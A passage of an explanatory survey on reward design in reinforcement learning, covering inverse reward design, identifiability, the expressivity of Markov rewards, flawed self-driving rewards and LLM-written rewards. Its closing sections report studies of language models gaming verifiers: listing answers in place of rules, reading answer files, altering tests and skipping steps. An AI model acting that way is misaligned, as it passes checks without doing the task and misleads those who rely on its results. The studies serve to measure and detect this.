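A designer who does write a reward by hand also provides evidence of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should interpret her reward in light of the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w\* the weights she intended and M̃ the training environment. They assume that

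P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where ξ is the course of events when an agent follows w̃ in M̃, and φ(ξ) lists its features. In other words, she probably wrote a reward that produces behaviour she likes in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward she may have intended.

Suppose the designer wrote a reward of 1 for a delivery and tested the robot only in rooms without vases. Any penalty for breaking a vase would have produced the same behaviour there, so the lack of a penalty in the written reward is no evidence of its size. The robot can plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. If the penalty could be 0, 0.3 or 0.7, the lowest possible return is about −0.03 for the short route and 0.314 for the safe one, so the robot goes round the vase.

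Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. Planning for the worst case worked even without a feature for lava, as long as the reward was based on raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the behaviour it had to explain now depended on the labels instead of directly on the readings. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

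Treating rewards as evidence can also make them easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common one. In studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was also 69.8% smaller. However, participants in the grid-world study could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the study tested the difficulty of tuning weights but not of deciding what one wants.

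*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that chooses which environment the designer should consider next, proposing the one where a revised reward would reveal most about her intentions. In a simulated driving task, the proposed environments were often edge cases where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in new situations improved faster as a result.

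### Why many rewards fit the same data

More than one reward can fit even unlimited data, a problem called partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible given each kind of data. For instance, demonstrations by an expert who makes mistakes cannot show whether the reward includes potential-based shaping. They also cannot show how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because the expert's choices depend only on the average over those outcomes.

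Suppose that squeezing past the vase breaks it half the time in training. Two rewards could then fit the same demonstrations:

| Reward | Vase breaks | Vase stays whole | Average in training | Average if the vase always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Alternative | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |

If somebody moves the vase so that squeezing past always breaks it, a robot that has learned the alternative reward will still earn 1 each time it squeezes past. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change in the new environment, some reward function that fits the training demonstrations perfectly will produce them.

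Comparisons can rule out the alternative reward, since people can see whether the vase broke. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and they compare every possible pair of clips, unlimited data determine the reward for every step that can happen in training. But if the training rooms contain no vases, the comparisons don't determine the reward for breaking one.

This result also depends on comparing clips of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. But it can still change which behaviour is best, as when an extra 0.2 per step made the coffee robot wander forever instead of delivering.

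People who never make mistakes reveal less about their preferences than people who do. If everyone always prefers A to C and C to B, the algorithm learns the order of the three clips but not how much better one is than another. It cannot determine whether an even chance of A or B is better than C, and so cannot determine how much risk to the vase the robot should accept.

Skalse and colleagues show that, despite this ambiguity, most of the kinds of data they studied are enough to find an optimal policy if the environment stays the same. The main exception is error-free comparisons. They also suggest collecting data in several environments, because a reward that fits the data by accident in one may not fit in another.

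### Whether people compare total reward

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward within it. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it delivers the coffee. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the desk and another shows it taking two steps away. Both totals are −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose at random, but most would surely prefer the first clip.

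Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best, which they call regret:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

The steps towards the desk have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to return.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. The average prediction error was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few comparisons, though both models led to it when there were many. The regret model makes its own questionable assumption, that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

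A later paper from the same research group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), defends the usual method. It considers the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage A\* and treats it as a reward. This does little harm, because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best policies stay the same. But if errors in the learned values give some loop of steps a positive total, the agent may prefer to go round it forever.

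Another response is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge by either total reward or regret, and their answers then fitted the chosen model better. Despite the better fit, rewards learned from people trained on total reward led to comparatively poor behaviour. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, only training on total reward carried over, perhaps because calculating regret was too tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that total reward remains attractive because it is simpler to use and many existing methods build on it.

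### Whether the reward has to be Markov

Most of these methods also assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward model cannot learn a task that no Markov reward expresses, however many answers people give. Delivering coffee is such a task if the robot's state contains only its position.

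Christiano and colleagues had already suggested giving the reward model the whole sequence of observations as a remedy, although their Atari reward model used only the last four. The people judging need the history too, because a two-second clip of the robot arriving at the desk may not show whether it fetched any coffee. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, so judging long tasks this way takes more of people's time.

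### Reward models and rubrics for language models

Both disputes matter less in the usual training of language models. The whole response counts as one action, so a clip has a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this largely removes the difference between total reward and regret, though they expect the difference to matter again when models train on tasks with many steps. The reward model also takes the entire prompt and response as input, so its score can depend on anything in them.

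Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, describe the standard recipe. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt x, and the reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other one and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This is the Bradley–Terry model again. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

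A reward model can be unreliable on material unlike its training data. In the *RLAR* experiments, researchers trained two language models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using rewards from different sources. When one learned reward model scored everything, Llama 3.1's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. It rose to 72.0% when GPT-5 judged the responses instead, and to 73.6% with the researchers' own system, in which an agent chooses a suitable reward model for each kind of question or writes a program to check the answers.

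The accuracy of the other language model, Qwen3, fell from 32% to zero on the same problems when it was trained with three of the learned reward models. But with one of those three, its accuracy on harder competition problems rose from 20% to 73%, which suggests that training had changed how it presented its answers rather than its ability to calculate. Llama got its best conversation score when trained with the GPT-5 judge, but GPT-5 also did the final grading, so the comparison favoured that judge.

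Developers can write a judge model's instructions as a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for travel advice might give two points for correct train times and one for mentioning a cheaper ticket, and deduct three for an invented booking. Developers can read and revise a rubric, which they cannot easily do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. But the points, like the penalty for the vase, determine how much one criterion counts against another, so the developer is again setting these trade-offs by hand.

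Somebody also has to interpret the criteria, and a model in training may learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2025 work by Buyl and others, who found that human raters had wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often differed in their judgements. In other studies they cite, people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

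## Which tasks a reward function can and cannot express

Whether a reward function can express a task depends on how much of the designer's ranking of policies it has to reproduce. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, a suitable reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this requirement too weak. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so they want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too. Many tasks have no Markov reward that meets this stricter requirement.

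### Three kinds of task and one theorem

Abel and colleagues looked for such limits in each of the three kinds of task they had proposed. They fix the environment, including its discount factor, and consider only policies that choose one action in each state. The value of a policy is its value from the starting state. A Markov reward then expresses:

- a set of acceptable policies, if they all share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one;
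- an ordering of policies, if their values stand in the relations the designer listed (higher, lower or equal);
- an ordering of trajectories, if the same holds for the discounted returns of courses of events of a fixed length.

An ordering of trajectories can specify a task such as "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least get to a halfway point in under 20". For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

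They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. Some of these failures are unsurprising. If the agent can never reach a certain state, policies that differ only in that state have the same value, so no reward can make one better than another. A more interesting example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all the others.

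### A robot that serves two offices

A smaller case shows why. A robot serves coffee or tea in one of two offices, then moves to the other office regardless of which drink it served. The designer wants the offices to get different drinks but does not care which office gets which. The state records only the office, so there are four policies. Let Vᵢⱼ be the value of serving drink i in the first office and drink j in the second, where 1 is coffee and 2 is tea.

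The drinks have no effect on where the robot goes next, so the discounted number of visits to each office is the same under every policy. If these totals are d₁ and d₂, then

Vᵢⱼ = d₁r(office 1, i) + d₂r(office 2, j)

and therefore

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. If V₁₂ and V₂₁ were both higher than V₁₁ and V₂₂, the right side would be larger than the left. So no Markov reward can rank both "different drinks" policies above both "same drink" policies.

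With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first office, d₁ is about 5.26 and d₂ about 4.74. Two possible rewards give these values:

| First office, second office | 1 for coffee in the first office, 1 for tea in the second | 1 for coffee in either office |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, coffee | 5.26 | 10 |
| Coffee, tea | 10 | 5.26 |
| Tea, coffee | 0 | 4.74 |
| Tea, tea | 4.74 | 0 |

The first reward makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst. The second is an example of what the looser version of the definition allows. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except tea in both offices. If the three acceptable policies had exactly the same value, the fourth would have that value too, but the second reward gives all three a higher value than the fourth.

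The result also holds if the drinks affect where the robot goes, although the values no longer add up as simply. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in only one state. Changing one drink in either of the two acceptable policies, which serve different drinks, produces an unacceptable policy that serves the same drink in both offices. So if either acceptable policy is not optimal, some unacceptable policy is at least as good. If both are optimal, then both drinks are optimal in both offices and all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues report that no choice of transitions or discount factor makes this task expressible.

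### A procedure that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and returns a suitable reward, or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

Vπ = Σ ρπ(s, a)r(s, a)

where ρπ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. In a known environment, the algorithm can calculate every ρ, which leaves only the rewards unknown. "This policy is better than that one" then becomes a linear inequality, and a linear program looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with some gap ε above zero. For the two offices, adding V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + ε to V₂₁ ≥ V₂₂ + ε gives V₁₂ + V₂₁ ≥ V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε. Since the two sums are equal, ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports that there is no reward.

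For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs an inequality only for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. The coffee grid has 432 states and four actions, which give about 10²⁶⁰ policies, but if only one policy is acceptable, it has just 1,296 such neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because any worse policy can reach the optimum through a series of one-state improvements, and this series has to pass through a neighbour. If the acceptable policies beat all their neighbours, they therefore beat every other policy.

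The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the designer's list, but a complete ordering of policies would be extremely long. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. A designer who knows these and can list the acceptable policies has already solved most of the problem, so the algorithm is more useful for testing whether a reward function can express a task than for designing rewards. If the designer may use only a few reward values, such as 0 and 1, finding a suitable reward function for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

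To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the two-office example, where the acceptable policies disagree in every state.

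Another theorem shows that even if a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, no single reward function may suit all of them. This matters when designers don't know which environment the agent will work in.

### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate study three classes of task that, unlike random sets of policies, designers might well care about. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random.

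In the first class, the agent has several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ and some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking exactly when a weighted sum

w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

with fixed weights does so. Suppose the robot serves two people, and the designer ranks policies by the expected return of whoever does worse. Serving only the first person gives returns of 1 and 0, and serving only the second gives 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to decide whom to serve gives each person 0.5, so the designer ranks it first. Under a weighted sum, the three policies are worth w₁, w₂ and (w₁ + w₂)/2, and the average of two numbers cannot exceed both. Skalse and Abate show that strict priorities and minimum thresholds fail too, except in degenerate cases, for instance when every policy meets the threshold. They compare the theorem to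 one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The second class involves attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent can have 5 for certain or a 50% chance of 11. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. A cautious designer might rank outcomes by the square root of the return, which gives 2.24 for the certain 5 and 1.66 for the gamble. But no Markov reward has this square root as its return. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, their returns must satisfy

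G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0

so one is just a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The difficulty is that the right choice can depend on what the agent already has. With 100 already collected and no discounting, the square root favours the gamble, at 10.27 on average against 10.25 for the certain 5. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and ignores past rewards.

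This theorem is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a Markov reward expressed Howard and Matheson's exponential form of risk aversion, because that calculation let the discount vary from step to step, whereas Skalse and Abate keep it constant. Their theorem also covers sequences of events that never happen in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a reward can express any attitude to risk because the state determines everything the agent has collected.

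Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no difference to the ranking. Suppose a door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. The reward would have to penalise going through the door only in the second building, although the state and the action are the same in both. The designer would have to work out by hand where the robot could get stuck in each building. Linear temporal logic does not help here, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

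Agents may still be able to learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, thresholds, risk and the avoidance of side effects. Each is built for one kind of objective, so a designer who uses it gives up the convenience of a method that works for any reward.

### A comparison of 17 formalisms

If Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, a designer might look for a way of stating objectives that can express them all. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, which they call formalisms. They count formalism X as at least as expressive as Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. The policies may choose actions at random, but the choice can depend only on the current state. The researchers determined whether X is at least as expressive as Y for all 289 ordered pairs.

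Many of the practical formalisms turn out to have different strengths, so neither of a pair covers the other:

- A temporal logic formula is either true or false of each run. It therefore cannot rank three routes with certain outcomes as first, second and third, which is easy with a reward.
- The long-run average reward ignores everything that happens only at the beginning. It cannot favour a delivery on step 8 over one on step 12 if the robot behaves identically afterwards.
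- Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, change only slightly when a policy changes slightly. Consider robots that leave for the coffee machine with some small probability on each step. "Eventually deliver the coffee" scores 1 for all of them and 0 for a robot that never leaves. A discounted reward cannot treat the slow robots as equally good and the motionless one as worse, because the slower a robot is, the closer its value comes to that of the motionless one.

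Two other formalisms can express tasks that none of these three can. One applies a function to the expected return, so it can express the task of succeeding in at least half of the runs, with no preference for higher success rates. The other, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on the action probabilities. It can rank a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two first moves above a robot that always chooses the first option and a robot that always chooses the second. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these five formalisms can express tasks that the other four cannot.

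Some formalisms cover many others. A function that can assign any number to each complete run covers Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and average reward. A formalism that applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns of several rewards covers all of these and the two additional ones. But using its full power may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 746,496 rewards on the coffee grid. The most expressive formalism is a ranking of all policies. It expresses everything by definition, but to write it down, the designer has to compare all the policies herself.

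Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominant and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claim about dominance, but the claim about optimisation is partly a suspicion, because they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise. Abel and Ho list several goal languages, including average reward and temporal logic, as compatible with dynamic programming and more expressive than Markov reward. "More expressive" is too simple, because the comparison of the 17 formalisms shows that average reward and temporal logic each lose some distinctions that a Markov reward can make.

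The results also assume that policies have no memory. If policies can depend on the history, a reward machine can distinguish two policies that visit every state and action equally often but in a different order. Some formalisms that are at least as expressive as reward machines in the main comparison cannot do this.

### What it costs to enlarge the state

Defenders of reward can reply that the state contained too little information. Suppose the state of the robot in the two offices includes the last drink it served, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for every drink that differs from the one before. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies are now worth 9 and both unacceptable ones are worth 0. Similarly, a reward function can express "always move in the same direction" if the state includes the last direction.

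Adding the last drink to the state makes the learning problem larger. The two offices become five states, because the robot starts with no last drink and can later arrive at either office having just served either drink. The number of deterministic policies rises from four to 32. The designer also has to know which fact is missing from the state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their algorithm to detect when a state representation may be insufficient for a task, but finding that no reward exists does not show the designer which fact to add.

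For some tasks, the fact missing from the state can take a huge number of values. An agent that ranks outcomes by the square root of its return, for example, needs to know how much it has collected so far. For other tasks, no amount of memory is enough. Which of two people does worse on average depends on all the robot's possible runs, but the robot can remember only the current one.

### What it costs to let the reward depend on history

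The designer could keep the state unchanged and make only the reward depend on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that the first four axioms then guarantee a suitable reward. However, computing that reward may require a complete memory of the history.

Abel and colleagues give two reasons for leaving such rewards out of their study. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which makes these rewards a poor target for learning. And once the reward depends on history, it is unclear whether the state should change too. In the two offices, the acceptable policies need no memory, but learning them without memory is difficult. Tea in the second office earns a reward only if the robot has just served coffee in the first, so the estimated value of tea shifts whenever the robot changes its behaviour in the first office. Adding the last drink to the state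 would prevent this, but that is the first reply again. A reward machine, with its finite memory, is a compromise between the two replies.

### What it costs to deny that a ranking of policies is a goal

Bowling and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that defining a goal as a set of policies leaves too small a role for intelligence. Such a definition already specifies what to do, so the agent has nothing left to work out. They instead define a goal as a preference between histories, independent of the environment.

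On this view, the example with the unreachable state is not a failure of reward, because the two policies produce the same histories and nobody who cares about histories could prefer one to the other. In the example with the two offices, the designer can prefer histories that contain different drinks to those that do not. But her preference violates the fifth axiom, under which adding the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them but not reverse it. She prefers tea in the second office after coffee in the first, and coffee after tea. Both papers therefore imply that no Markov reward expresses this task while the state records only the office.

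The two theorems are compatible because they use different definitions of a task. Abel and colleagues ask whether a reward can reproduce a given ranking of memoryless policies in one known environment with a fixed discount. Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences between histories a reward can reproduce in any environment, with a discount that may vary by step. Any differences in their results, as with the unreachable state, come from these definitions.

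The second definition has its own drawbacks. Histories record what the agent observed and did, but not what it could have done, so "always be able to return" no longer counts as a goal unless the designer's observations happen to show whether a return is possible. The designer must also accept the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that writing a Markov reward commits her to treating everything as comparable, even breakfast and a walk on the beach.

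They also write that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, but it rules out only some of them. They base the claim on a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so independence requires the same choice both times. However, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return dislikes risk and still satisfies independence. A Markov reward cannot express this agent's preferences because they violate the fifth axiom.

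Subramani and colleagues point out that if only finitely many runs are possible and the designer judges policies by the probabilities of those runs, any complete ranking that cannot be expressed by assigning a number to each run must violate independence or continuity. In such an environment, a designer who accepts both axioms therefore gains nothing from a more expressive formalism. But a designer does need one to set a fixed limit on breakages or to put safety ahead of any gain in speed.

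## Whether designers can write the reward they mean

A suitable reward for the coffee robot would give 1 for a delivery and a large enough penalty for breaking the vase, using states that record both events. The designer still has to find this reward, and her first attempt left out the vase. Researchers have looked for similar mistakes in rewards written by people or language models, and in the automatic checks that companies use to train language models.

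### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

One test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both undiscounted totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher total.

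Another test measures how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash halfway is worth −50. If the car completes a trip with probability p, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one crash every 55 km. To require at least a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the value of a crash to about −1,000,000.

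Knox and colleagues compared these thresholds with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers may have a reason to keep the penalty low, because an agent that drives badly can learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value during training. In both cases, the final reward still reflects how much risk is acceptable.

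At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded the car for following advice about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the papers studied in detail used such rewards, and none of them separated the advice from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy, although Ng, Harada and Russell had published a way to add rewards without changing the best policy in 1999. One team did notice that its cars took poor lines around a racetrack because the reward kept them in the middle.

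### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. The designers would have noticed a car driving in circles to collect reward, which may be why the review found none. Trial and error did not correct the rewards' ranking of crashing and staying parked, because a designer who watches a car drive tolerably well doesn't see how its reward compares those two outcomes.

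Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the conditions in which the designer tested it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computer experiments that a reward can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found signs of this when they observed experts designing rewards. Designers run this risk because they often replace a plain reward for success with a more informative one that they tune by hand.

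Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judged each combination of state and action separately, although the agent maximises total reward. This can go wrong in the food-and-water grid of Singh, Lewis and Barto, where success means avoiding hunger and a thirsty agent cannot eat. Suppose the agent is hungry except just after eating and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The designer gives a reward of 1 for a step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 if it is only hungry and 0 if it is thirsty. Each value looks sensible by itself, but if the food and the water are three squares apart, an agent that goes back and forth between them averages about 0.68 per step, less than the 0.73 or so it would get by staying at the water and never eating.

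### A score for checking a reward before training

A designer might catch such errors by comparing the reward's ranking of some sample runs with a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score when the runs continue forever and have the same distribution of starting states.

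In the driving example, a fourth option might complete the trip 90% of the time and crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a sensible person ranks it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs in the food-and-water grid and repeatedly chose the better of two rewards. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the scores, and 95% when they saw both the scores and a chart of the rankings. Without the scores, more than half did no better than chance.

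The experiment was easier than real reward design in some ways. Participants chose between existing rewards rather than writing their own, and the "expert" was a formula that counted the steps without hunger. The score also depends on which runs the person ranks. If none of the coffee robot's sample runs includes a vase, a reward with no penalty for breaking one can still score 1.

### Rewards written by language models

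Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark study from October 2026, describes the usual procedure:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes several reward functions as computer programs.
2. The system checks that the programs run.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward.
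4. The system scores the policies, using either the benchmark's own measure or a vision-language model that looks at images of the behaviour.
5. The language model receives feedback on the best reward and writes new versions of it.

In one round of a method called Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The policies trained on these rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

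*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search. The study also tests 30 separate design choices, of which only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
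- using task success to score the candidates;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

Many more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, had small or inconclusive effects. A simple combination of choices, found after trying 24 configurations, did better overall than all but one of the published methods, even though it had no access to the benchmark's score. A version with access to a reference signal ranked first.

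Revisions mostly changed the weights in the reward's sum of terms and rarely changed its structure. The study also measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's own reward, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. In 40 combinations of method and task on one set of robot arm tasks, five rounds of revision brought the reward significantly closer in one case and moved it further away in ten. A closer reward did not predict a better policy. The search was finding rewards that helped an agent learn, which is a different aim from recovering the benchmark's reward.

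### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers then rated task completion in 257 video clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They compared their ratings with the benchmark scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.78 for robot arm tasks such as opening a drawer, but 0.26 for a humanoid that had to walk or crawl.

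Nine of the humanoid's 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's target reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether learning was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the fault was in the benchmark's human-designed reward, which scored unnatural movement too generously.

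On tasks where a robot arm helps a patient, the correlation was also low, at 0.36, but here the raters were often too generous. The videos did not always show whether the tool was touching its target. One policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

The ratings come from only two people, who both helped write the study, and they agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). But they agreed almost completely about the humanoid, whose backwards hopping is hard to count as walking.

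### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers often call such behaviour reward hacking. Knox and colleagues object that the term unfairly blames the agent for correctly maximising a flawed reward. The formal definition, which Skalse and others proposed in 2022, blames nobody, because it concerns only the reward. Let J be a policy's expected return under the true reward and Ĵ its expected return under the proxy, the reward that the designer actually wrote. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

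Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the written reward but makes the result worse.

The obvious reward for the coffee robot is hackable because it ranks the short route above the safe one. If the designer would rather have no coffee than a broken vase, the reward with a penalty of 0.5 is hackable too, although it does no harm while the safe route is open. Whether a hackable reward causes trouble depends on which policies training reaches.

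### How often language models exploit their checks

Companies often train language models on mathematics and programming with a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and assigns the reward. Designers then don't have to write a formula for good reasoning, but the verifier can accept wrong answers.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a verifier accepts if it checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train. The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains, which leaves a real rule correct but makes a list fail. Models trained with verifiers, such as GPT-5, often gave lists, while the models trained without them never did.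 Harder puzzles and longer reasoning increased the number of lists. GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Agents that use tools have more ways to exploit a check, such as reading files that contain the answers, altering the test or skipping required steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used such exploits on tasks that could be solved honestly. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning raises the rate but does not prove it, because the two models also differ in other parts of their later training.

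Difficulty had a clearer effect. When Thaman made the honest solutions longer without adding new ways to cheat, all 13 models cheated more often. The two that had never cheated on the standard tasks reached rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, although an increase this small in a single model could be due to chance. Cheating also rose sharply when a series of tasks first included a step whose result the agent could not check.

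Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models on 89 programming tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded whether it did. The instructions contained either no warning or one of several warnings:

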